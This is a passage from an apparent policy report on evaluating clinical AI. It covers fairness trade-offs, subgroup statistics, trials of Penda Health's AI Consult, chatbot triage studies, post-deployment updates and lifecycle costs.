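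Removing those other entries as well soon becomes impractical. For example, a diagnosis of diabetes is more common in some groups than others, but a model of kidney disease needs it. Kusner and Loftus describe the dilemma as a choice between discarding all the data and keeping biased data. Some models also need the attribute itself, as when sex helps to predict stroke. A hospital that deletes race and sex from its records also can no longer check whether a tool works equally well for everyone. It is better to keep such attributes for testing and decide separately, with a stated medical reason, whether the model should use them.

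### When fairness measures conflict

Suppose a hospital does record group membership and tests a tool on 1,000 people from each of two groups. The disease is four times as common in Group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 200 | 50 |
| Ill people flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 30% |
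| Share of the group flagged | 24% | 13.5% |

The tool satisfies equalised odds, a common measure of fairness, because its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. It is unfair by another measure, because a flag is correct two times in three in Group A but less than one time in three in Group B. It also fails demographic parity, because it flags 24% of Group A and 13.5% of Group B.

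The hospital could raise the cut-off for Group B until the tool flagged only 36 people, 24 of them ill. Flagged people in both groups would then be equally likely to be ill, but the tool would miss 26 of the 50 ill people in Group B instead of ten. If the hospital instead lowered the cut-off until the tool flagged 24% of Group B, at least 190 of the 240 people flagged would be healthy.

A better tool would reduce these conflicts but not end them. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that a tool can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions across groups unless it is perfect or the groups have the same prevalence. This conflict became famous through COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. ProPublica journalists showed that its error rates differed by race, and its maker replied that its predictions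 were equally reliable for both races.

What happens to patients after software flags them can help decide which fairness measure matters most. If a flag leads to a quick test that everyone finds equally tolerable, people with the same risk have the same claim to it. The hospital should then use one threshold probability for everyone, check that predicted risks are accurate in each group, and accept that the software will flag a larger share of some groups than others. If a flag can lead to someone being denied an operation, false positives do more harm, and the hospital should first compare specificity across groups. Either choice depends on a sound label, because software trained to predict the cost of care can look fair while ranking sick people too low.

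### What a subgroup check can establish

Many hospitals will have too few patients to make these comparisons precisely. If a tool detects 18 of 20 cases in a small group, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The tool might miss anywhere from one case in 30 to nearly one in three. If it detects 180 of 200 cases, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%.

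Comparing groups takes even more data. If the true sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in another, a study needs about 200 people with the disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of people have the disease, that means testing about 10,000 people from each group. A small study that finds no significant difference therefore gives little reassurance, and an assessor should ask for the confidence interval for the difference.

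Checking many groups for bias can produce false alarms. If a tool works equally well in 20 groups, on average one will still fall outside its 95% margin by chance. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes an audit of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The audit flagged five subgroups, but the intervals for the smaller ones overlapped the overall result. The evidence was firmer for the 1,840 patients aged 80 or over, for whom the model's AUC was 0.85 (interval 0.83 to 0.87), compared with 0.90 overall.

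Even a large and precise check can mislead. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real disparities. If selection has distorted the data, the check may be invalid unless the team makes explicit assumptions about how that happened. The Delhi TB programme, for example, gave sputum tests only to people with flagged X-rays, so nobody could use its results to compare the software's sensitivity in men and women.

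### STANDING Together and NetHope's gender toolkit

Two sets of guidance can help an assessor ask about these problems. Alderman and colleagues drew up the STANDING Together recommendations with contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 cover what dataset creators should document. Creators should state where the data came from, which groups are missing and why, whether people reported their own ethnicity and gender, and how missing values differ between groups. They should also identify measurements and labels at high risk of bias, such as cost used as a proxy for need.

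The other 11 recommendations are for people who use the data to build or test a tool. These users should name the groups at risk of worse performance before testing begins, then report results for each group with a measure of uncertainty. They should also check for unexpected gaps in other groups and disclose any adjustment meant to make the groups' results more equal. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse such adjustments, because researchers still disagree about whether they are valid.

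A buyer can turn these recommendations into questions for a supplier and treat a missing answer as a risk. But disclosure alone would not have prevented the care-management error, because predicting cost was normal in the industry. An actuaries' review of ten such tools judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Someone still had to compare the scores with patients' health to find the error. Publishing more detail can also endanger people, for example where data on sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment, so the recommendations allow totals in place of individual records.

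NetHope's *Gender Equitable AI Toolkit* goes beyond the bias questions in the organization's suitability framework by adding stopping points. The first of its eight project stages includes the question "Is an AI/ML solution necessary?" Teams break down their data by gender and by combinations such as gender and age, set a minimum level of representation, and hold the tool at "deployment gates" until it meets fairness standards. They also plan how to withdraw it if they can't resolve an unfair bias.

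But the toolkit leaves the hardest judgements to its users. It gives no figure for adequate representation. Its advice on labels covers who assigns them and how well those people agree, so a team could follow it and still build a model that predicts cost instead of health need. NetHope also suggests combining several fairness measures into one score, which would hide the conflict between them. For a small charity, the most useful parts are the breakdown by gender and the plan for withdrawal, since neither requires an outside auditor.

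### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests show that bias varies from tool to tool. *Evaluating sex bias in artificial intelligence-based echocardiographic analysis* compared heart-ultrasound software with clinicians' measurements. Errors did not differ significantly by sex on five of seven measures. Of the other two, one had larger errors in men and the other in women. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* cites research models that performed 11% to 12% worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients than the average across groups. *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* cites a heart-failure model that performed less well for young Black women, a gap that separate checks by race and by sex could miss.

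Hswen, Naslund and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Y*, applied a ten-point ethical checklist to six population-health projects and found that most failed on points such as access and local validation. They were judging their own work in at least one case, so the results may be generous. One project did well by retraining a suicide-risk model on data from the Native American community that would use it. In a study of TB software, unrest led to fuel restrictions that left the X-ray machine without power, and better training data would not have helped the people who went without screening.

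Most of this evidence concerns accuracy on stored data. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* reports that it is still unclear how development biases affect tools in real use. Susanto and colleagues cite a review of AI evaluations in clinical settings. Every study in that review took place in a high-income country, and 91% were in secondary or tertiary care. A rural clinic in a poorer country will therefore rarely find a published test on patients like its own.

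### Biased compared with whom?

Refusing a biased tool, like rejecting predictive optimization, is open to the objection that the people who now make the decision may do worse. Clinicians wrote the negative descriptions in Black patients' notes. In the care-management programme, doctors corrected little of the software's bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores and 29.2% if they had enrolled those with the worst predicted health.

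Those doctors had seen the software's scores, so the figures don't show how they would have chosen without it. The figures do show that human review is a poor safeguard against a bad label. They also suggest that repairing software can be easier than changing many doctors' habits, though faulty software repeats the same error in every hospital that uses it.

The objection is a reason to require a comparison from the supplier. Susanto and colleagues want tests to compare clinicians who have AI support with the same clinicians unaided, and an assessor should ask for that result for each group. Suppose doctors now find 70% of cases in Group A and 50% in Group B, and with a new tool they would find 90% and 60%. The gap would widen from 20 points to 30, but more people in both groups would get a diagnosis, so rejecting the tool to keep the gap small would harm both groups.

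The answer can change when treatment is scarce. Suppose each group has 100 people with the disease and the hospital can treat only 100 in total, dividing the places in proportion to the cases found in each group. Group B would get about 42 places now and 40 with the tool, so its members would be less likely to be treated even though more of them would be diagnosed. The comparison therefore has to include the care each group receives.

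### Choosing a remedy

If the comparison leaves a group worse off, the source of the bias narrows the choice:

| Choice | When it fits | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | The records contain a better measure of what staff need to know | Whether the new label has its own bias |
| Collect data | A group is missing or too small to test, or the outcome is known only for people who received care | Whether the group agrees, and whether results will arrive before practice changes |
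| Restrict use | The tool works for some groups or purposes but not others | Whether staff can tell who is covered, and whether everyone else keeps care at least as good as now |
| Refuse | The tool would worsen care for a group, and no repair or restriction would prevent it | Whether existing practice is better for that group |

Relabelling suited the care-management software because the records already contained diagnoses and laboratory results. But a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, so the new label may still underestimate their illness. The developer should check it against a measure that depends less on access to care, such as blood tests in a random sample.

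The data a team needs depends on the cause of the bias. If a group is missing from the data, the team needs more of its members. If a device misreads some patients, more readings from the same device won't correct the error, so the team needs a second, more reliable measurement from those patients.

A restriction can limit which patients a tool is used for or what staff may use it to do. A hospital could keep the usual two human readers for a group in which an image-reading tool has failed, as long as those patients don't wait longer as a result. The HIV clinic could use its missed-visit score to choose which patients to offer phone calls, but forbid staff to use it to refuse anyone a longer drug supply. To enforce this, the clinic might show the score only to the counsellors who make the calls.

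Kusner and Loftus give two signs that no algorithm is suitable: ethnicity or another demographic trait influences nearly every piece of information, or earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. It is also right to refuse the heart model trained on unequal diagnoses if the hospital wants to use it to ration scans and cannot scan a random sample. The model's precise-looking scores would seem to justify withholding scans from people in the second group, whose disease doctors would keep missing. The hospital could instead offer a scan to everyone whose symptoms meet a published rule, and record who gets one.

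## Language models that need no local training data

Too few cases, unreliable labels or groups missing from the data can stop a team from training its own model. A ready-made language model avoids this problem because its supplier has already trained it on a large amount of text. A clinic adapts the model by writing a prompt, a set of instructions that the software sends with each request. The assessor then needs to check whether the clinic has cases to test the model on and people who can judge its answers, rather than whether it has enough data to train one. A clinic with no usable database can often find both. For example, its nurses could write up 100 typical patients, and two experienced doctors could mark the model's advice on each.

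Penda Health, a chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult this way. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and comments on possible mistakes. Its prompt contains a summary of clinical guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and a few sample responses (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Nobody retrained the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, so Penda can replace it with another.

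### What a cheap demonstration leaves out

Anyone with a chatbot account can paste in a guideline, describe a patient and get a sensible answer within minutes, so a language model can impress a committee before anyone has looked for problems. A predictive model takes months of data work before anyone sees a result, and that work often exposes a bad label or a group missing from the data.

The first version of Penda's software, in February 2024, gave advice when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background. When a clinician finishes a part of the record, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns green (no concern), yellow (optional advice) or red (a warning that the clinician must acknowledge).

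Testing this version revealed faults that would not have appeared in a demonstration. Advice that arrived as the patient left for the laboratory came too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan. Acknowledging one red warning could set off another. The tool became too slow when many clinicians used it at once, until engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017, and a clinic with paper records would first have to adopt electronic ones.

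### What to check locally

A model that misunderstands a question can't answer it safely. The *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), from the global health non-profit PATH, cites tests in which GPT-4o scored 12 to 20 percentage points lower on medical reasoning in African and South Asian languages than in English. PATH adds that health workers often mix languages, as in "blood pressure low hai", which models trained on standard text can misread. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared five models using questions from Rwandan health workers, and one of the models could not write Kinyarwanda at all.

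A test should therefore use the language that staff will use. SMARThealth GPT is a chatbot for community health workers in rural India, who will read its answers in Hindi or Telugu, but clinicians first judged those answers in English. Such a review can detect bad medical advice, but it can't show whether the translation is accurate.

Medically correct advice can also be useless if a clinic can't carry it out. Early in its rollout, Penda had to stop AI Consult from recommending tests that its clinics didn't offer. Judges should mark whether staff could follow the advice with the drugs, equipment and referral options they have.

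Invented and omitted facts need different checks. A doctor can catch an invented symptom by comparing a summary with the original record. An omission, such as a missing allergy, is harder to notice because the summary still reads well. A clinic could plant mistakes in sample notes and count how many the tool misses.

A small audit can also miss unsafe advice. Penda's staff audited 100 random cases from the first version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could judge, a result compatible with unsafe advice in up to 3% of cases. In a later trial of the rebuilt tool, a panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 11 unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so. If 1.1% of answers are unsafe, an audit of 99 will find none of them about one time in three. Because the panel reviewed red warnings, it also couldn't count the cases where the tool wrongly showed green.

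Privacy depends on what patient data leaves the clinic. In the same trial, Penda removed names, contact details and national identity numbers before the model processed the notes. A clinic that copies this approach should check free text for other identifying details, because a phrase such as "the headteacher's youngest son" can identify someone in a small town. It also needs to know where the supplier processes the notes, how long it keeps them and whether it may use them to train models.

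### Two studies of AI Consult

Korom and colleagues studied the rebuilt tool between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave it to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who treat patients after three years of training and a one-year internship. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

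| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided | Implied share of visits with this error without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 | 28% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 | 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 | 55% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. With so many errors to prevent, even a modest percentage reduction affects many patients. But the physicians saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

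In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial that measured patient outcomes. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. They counted treatment as having failed if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

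Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, for example, the AI group saw 329 patients and the other group saw 24. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the adjusted change in odds, and neither the raw nor the adjusted difference is statistically significant.

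The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was ambitious for a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Six Kenyan family physicians also rated 2,000 of the notes. With AI Consult, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But the tool made no significant difference to antibiotic prescribing for fever, treatment of high blood pressure or diagnosis of malnutrition. This fits the suspicion that the notes improved more than the care did, though some of these groups were small.

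The model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. In the adjusted analysis, the tool prevented an estimated five failures per 1,000 patients, which would put the model fees at $8 per failure prevented. The interval runs from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the tool may prevent none.

Penda had already made some of the easier improvements. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple rule-based reminders to its records, which, together with other quality improvement work, raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. A clinic without such reminders might gain more from AI Consult than Penda did, but it should first estimate how much it would gain from the reminders.

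### When the public asks the questions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems, drawn from a set of ten. The study ran between August and October 2024. Each person had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they based that choice on. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

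Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing the level of care, and the comparison group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

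In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and only seven of those people added more later. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in just 66% to 73% of all conversations. People were also poor at picking the right condition from the models' suggestions, which averaged about two per conversation, a third of them right.

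Wording also mattered, and Andrew Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that "very, very small words make very big differences." Two people gave GPT-4o similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and it told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to hospital.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. In several cases a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, while people using the model scored below 20% on the matching description. The researchers also replaced the volunteers with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores did not predict which problems real people would find hard.

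The volunteers were not ill, and someone with a frightening headache might put more effort into the conversation, or might panic. The models are also now old. Newer ones would probably have more medical knowledge, but a lack of it was not the main problem here.

### Judging a model together with its users

If every correct condition in the volunteers' final answers came from the model, their success rate was roughly the chance that the model mentioned a relevant condition times the chance that the person then reported it. With 69% for the first and 50% for the second, the success rate is 35%. If the model mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations and people reported it as often as before, the rate would rise to 48%. If clearer answers led people to report the condition 80% of the time, the rate would rise to 55% without the model mentioning relevant conditions more often.

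Penda's clinicians had advantages that the volunteers lacked. The software sent their notes to the model, so they didn't have to decide what to mention. Each warning identified a particular problem, which they were trained to judge. This may explain the better results, but the two studies measured different things, so they can't prove that language models help clinicians but not the public.

Even at Penda, clinicians often didn't follow good advice. In the first month, those with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues whose warnings the software recorded but didn't display. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached people who ignored warnings and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, and the tool's effect grew. In the later trial, which added no such incentives, clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the red warnings that the panel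 reviewed, although the panel considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate.

An assessor should therefore treat the model and its users as one intervention. The exam score a supplier reports for a model, or a test on written cases, can rule out a bad model, but before choosing one the clinic has to watch its own staff or patients use it and compare their decisions with those of people without it.

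### A tool that changes after the assessment

Even a careful test can go out of date. In *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (2026), Hill, Pulsford and colleagues at the University of Sheffield advise NICE on this problem. They define frontier AI as AI whose effects depend on how an organisation sets it up and which can change in important ways after deployment. This includes an assistant built into patient records, but usually not an X-ray program with one fixed output and rare, controlled updates.

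Health technology assessment normally assumes that hospitals will use the same product that was studied. Hill and colleagues explain that a frontier system can change without a new name or version number. The supplier may replace the model, or someone may alter its instructions, the documents it draws on, its safety controls or its place in the working day. They call the result "evidence decay". Evidence for other treatments also ages as patients and practice change, but a drug's formula stays the same.

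Penda changed AI Consult while Korom and colleagues were studying it, adjusting the prompt, the warning thresholds and the speed during the first month. Publication adds further delay. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), a Nigerian study of ChatGPT-3.5, appeared in November 2026, four years after OpenAI launched the model. Findings about people may last longer than findings about models, because clinicians could ignore good warnings from any model.

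Hill and colleagues want NICE to tie each recommendation to a version, a configuration and a use, and to require a plan for managing changes. Some changes should always prompt a review, such as a new group of patients, more autonomy for the software or weaker safety controls. Warning signs in practice, such as new harms or worse results in one group, should also always prompt one.

Setting the threshold for a review is difficult because suppliers have a reason to make updates without disclosing them if every small change triggers a review, but a harmful change can pass unnoticed if few changes do. NICE has also struggled to carry out the reviews it scheduled for ordinary treatments. Hill and colleagues rate version-specific guidance as moderately feasible, and detailed specifications and change plans as longer-term aims.

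A clinic can protect itself more simply by keeping its test cases and rerunning them after every change. Once the cases exist, this takes little beyond the judges' time. The contract should require notice of updates and, if possible, let the clinic keep the old version until it has tested the new one. A clinic that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can freeze the version and keep notes on site, but it has to maintain the machines. Rerunning the cases tests only the model's answers, so staff should also watch for changes in how often warnings appear and how often colleagues follow them.

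### Producing local evidence

PATH's *Designing Trust* (2025) is a playbook for building a set of test cases from local practice. The team decides who will use the tool and for what, then trains frontline workers to record the questions that arise in their work. Local clinicians write answers, and the team removes errors, standardises the entries and has experts compare the clinicians' answers with those of several models. PATH and its partners did this in three countries:

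| Country | Who supplied the questions | Who answered them | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 145 nurses | 51 clinicians | 5,107 answered cases, about 500 of them judged by experts |
| Nigeria | 283 community health extension workers | 66 doctors | Over 9,000 question-and-answer pairs in five languages, some with images or sound |
| Rwanda | 101 community health workers | 20 clinicians | About 5,600 pairs in English and Kinyarwanda, about 500 of them judged by experts |

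*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from models and clinicians in Kenya. Judges scored the answers for accuracy, safety, communication and fit with local conditions, without knowing whether a clinician or a model had written them. Including clinicians' answers allows a direct comparison with the models, which an exam score alone does not.

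Few clinics could repeat this work at full size, but they could use the same method on a smaller scale. If staff wrote 300 cases and local judges found no dangerous answers, the clinic could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers to similar questions would be dangerous. Using another language model as the judge would be cheaper, but it may overrate the tool. Penda's visits had 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult when GPT-4.1 rated them, but only 13% fewer when physicians did. A clinic could check whether the model's scores are too high by having people score a sample of the answers.

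PATH's method tests answers to written questions, so it can't show what a health worker would do with those answers. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, planned a test closer to practice, using transcripts of real consultations between Rwandan health workers and their patients. That test would also not show whether the workers would follow the advice.

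Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), funded by the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, pays for studies of AI tools in routine care. According to J-PAL's *EVAH Request for Proposals (RFP)* (2026), it covers tools that help frontline health workers make clinical decisions in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia. Applicants choose between two pathways. Pathway A studies examine whether staff take up the tool and whether it fits their work. Pathway B studies measure its effects on decisions, health, efficiency or fairness, and require a tool that already works reliably.

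An organisation in one of these regions must lead each project, and at least 80% of the money should go to organisations there. The tool can be a simple adaptation of an existing language model. Developers may join a team, but the team must include people who can evaluate the tool rigorously.

These rules should produce more evidence of the kind that ministries lack. But the programme excludes chatbots for patients, so it won't pay for the tests with real users that Bean and colleagues recommend before public release. Serious harm is also rare in primary care, so Pathway B studies there may meet the same difficulty as the Penda trial. Applicants could choose a condition with more frequent bad outcomes, or measure a decision that other research has linked to health, such as prompt referral of women with pre-eclampsia.

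### Tasks that suit a language model

A language model is most useful when the task involves free text, the user can check the result quickly and a mistake is easy to correct. The same model can therefore suit one job in a clinic and be a poor choice for another:

| Task | Relevant evidence | Is a language model suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the notes of a consultation | Hill and colleagues cite evaluations that found less paperwork, but also warn of errors and omissions | Yes, if the clinician has time to check the draft |
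| Comment on a clinician's notes | Better notes at Penda, without a proven benefit to patients | Worth a trial where records are electronic |
| Answer health workers' questions in a local language | GPT-4o scored lower outside English | Only after a test in that language |
| Advise the public on whether to seek care | No better than people's usual sources in the study by Bean and colleagues | Not until real users have tested it |
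| Apply a fixed rule, such as a dose by weight | Penda's rule-based reminders helped to raise adherence | No, an ordinary program gives the same answer every time |

Newer products may still give the public poor advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) reports a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the severity of more than half of medical emergencies. The study used an exam-style format in which the chatbot could not ask questions, so it may do better in ordinary conversation. That still needs to be tested with real people, including those who leave out their most important symptom.

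Estimating a patient's risk without local data is harder. A language model will readily produce a figure such as "30%", but a clinic needs records of past patients with known outcomes to check the model's calibration. With those records, the clinic could also fit a regression and compare it with the language model.

The software also becomes less suitable as it takes over more steps. Hill and colleagues describe a system, studied on 500 online urgent-care visits, that questions the patient, writes the notes and proposes a diagnosis and treatment before a clinician reviews the case. An early mistake can affect every later step. A clinician who sees only a summary may not notice that the software never asked about chest pain, so a hospital testing such a system should have some of its reviewers read the whole conversation.

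## Resources over the life cycle

Penda's reported cost of four cents per patient covered the language model, but not the engineers, clinic champions and coaching that its tool also needed. A tool's total cost of ownership includes all of these costs, from planning to retirement, whoever pays them.

Published economic evaluations of AI often leave out the costs of implementing and operating it. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites a review of 117 such evaluations, of which only 28% reported the cost of implementation and 57% the cost of operation. AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point* describes another review, which covered 31 radiology studies. Nearly all of them found their tool cost-effective, but fewer than half counted the cost of adopting it.

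Some cost figures come from developers. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a Korean study of software that predicts deaths in intensive care, used a developer's estimate of about $890 per admission. The estimate isn't broken down, so a hospital can't tell how much of it would pay for integration or training.

### Nine stages and who pays for them

| Stage | People | Infrastructure | Main cost | Who usually pays |
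|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Frontline staff, a manager, an analyst | Existing records | Time for interviews and baseline counts | The department |
| Preparing data | Data engineers, clinicians who assign labels | Secure storage, links between systems | Cleaning and labelling | The supplier, or the hospital or a research grant if the hospital builds |
| Building or buying | Developers, or a panel of clinical, IT and procurement staff | Computers for training a model, if building | Development, or a licence and the panel's time | A grant, a central fund or the hospital |
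| Integration | Hospital IT staff and the supplier's engineers | Connections to patient records or image archives | Engineering and extra hardware | The hospital's IT budget, beyond what the contract covers |
| Local validation | Clinicians and a statistician | Stored local cases, a silent trial | Checking the answers | The department, in staff time |
| Training | Trainers and every user | A practice version | Hours away from patients | The department, in staff time |
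| Monitoring | A named owner, an analyst, clinicians who check cases | A dashboard linked to outcomes | Staff time every month | The hospital, often with no budget for it |
| Updating | Engineers, clinicians who retest | A test version and saved cases | Fees and retesting | The supplier for the software, the hospital for the retesting |
| Retirement | IT, records and legal staff, trainers | An archive and a replacement | Moving data, retraining staff | The hospital |

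NetHope's resource questions would identify most of the people in this table, but a hospital also needs to record whose budget covers each item. Otherwise the cost falls on the department least able to refuse it.

A tool that seems free can still be expensive. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American health system that offered note-writing software to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user. Ten people installed it, trained the clinicians and fixed problems. If each of them cost $100,000 a year, their work cost over $400 per clinician per year. Hospitals may also give a supplier the right to use patients' records commercially in return for a lower bill.

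### The NHS rollout of AI for chest imaging

In 2023 NHS England gave £21 million to regional imaging networks to introduce software that reads chest X-rays or CT scans. The programme covered 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, an average of about £320,000 a trust. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the 12 networks between March and September 2024. They conducted 51 interviews with staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents.

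NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the software in December. The three networks the team studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. Of the 66 trusts, 24 were using the tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025, 18 months after the planned start.

Much of the delay came from procurement, contracting and setup at each trust rather than from the software itself. Each network received between four and nine tenders, and some selection panel members felt unable to tell the products apart. Every network then had to deal with queries from losing suppliers, some of whom brought legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. After contracts were signed, engineers often had to repeat the integration at each trust because the trusts used different image archives. Many trusts also refused safety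 and data-protection forms that didn't match their own templates.

*Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), the team's full report, found that the contracts covered the supplier's set-up and running charges. It found no extra money for the additional IT equipment that some trusts needed, or for training, safety paperwork and project management. Staff did this work on top of their usual jobs, and where a trust had no project manager, clinicians often took on part of that role.

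A second phase found that implementation costs were modest for a radiology department, according to Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). Total costs were lower than in the period just before the software was introduced, but the trusts had reconstructed their costs afterwards, with notable gaps. Some had also reorganised their reporting around the same time, which was already shortening waits before the AI went live, so the software may not have caused the savings. Patients' health was only negligibly better, which fits the English trial in which prioritising X-rays did not bring forward cancer diagnoses.

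The findings may understate the difficulty elsewhere. These trusts had central funding and could share advice at weekly national meetings, and one of the two networks that did not take part in the study had serious implementation problems.

### A five-year sum for one tool

Suppose a hospital with 600 nurses wants a language model to draft nurses' end-of-shift handover notes. Wang and Wang describe such a system at three Taiwanese hospitals, where the model cost between $1,871 and $2,464 a month to run. The calculation below uses the higher figure, an estimate cited by Callahan and colleagues of $200,000 for integrating a model, and an engineer's salary of $100,000, which is close to the published minimum in Natarajan and colleagues. The other figures are assumptions that a hospital would replace with its own.

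| Item | Basis | Year 1 | Each later year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees | About $2,500 a month | $30,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Integration with patient records | Published estimate | $200,000 | None | $200,000 |
| Monitoring, repairs and updates | Half of an engineer's time | $50,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Testing on local cases | 100 clinician hours at $100, then 50 a year | $10,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
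| Training | One hour per nurse at $50, then 100 new nurses a year | $30,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Retirement | Assumed | None | $20,000, in year 5 only | $20,000 |
| Total | | $320,000 | $90,000, or $110,000 in year 5 | $700,000 |

A quote covering only the model fees would be $150,000, about a fifth of the total. Some quotes include basic integration or support, so the buyer should ask which items in the table the price covers. The total does not include the work of defining the problem and choosing a product.

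Economists usually give later costs less weight, because money not yet spent can be put to other uses. With a discount rate of r, the total over five years is

C₁ + C₂/(1 + r) + C₃/(1 + r)² + C₄/(1 + r)³ + C₅/(1 + r)⁴,

where C₁ is the cost in the first year, and so on. At 3%, the rate in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening*, an Indian study, the total falls only to about $672,000 because nearly half of the spending comes in the first year.

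This also means that a project which loses its funding early is poor value. If the money runs out after two years, the hospital has already spent $410,000. Retiring the tool brings that to $430,000, or $215,000 per year of use, compared with $140,000 per year if it runs for five years. Keeping it for the remaining three years would cost the hospital another $290,000 from its own budget, including retirement. A donor who had paid only the model fees for the first two years would have contributed $60,000 of the $410,000.

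At $50 an hour, the tool would have to save nurses about 233 hours a month to be worth $140,000 a year, or 358 hours if it lasted only two years. The Taiwanese hospitals estimated savings of between 474 and 981 hours a month, so the investment appears worthwhile. But Wang and Wang point out that saved time reduces spending only if the hospital cuts overtime, treats more patients or moves staff elsewhere. Saving a few minutes per nurse per shift may only make the shift less rushed, which is a benefit but doesn't help pay the engineer.

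The closest published total is lower than this sum. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on children's imaging, cites an estimate of $1.7 million over five years, including labour, for a platform with four tools, or $425,000 per tool. A hospital can save money by sharing one platform among several tools if each is worth using. The article states that no published analysis was known to cover the costs of every stage.

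### Drift and the work of monitoring

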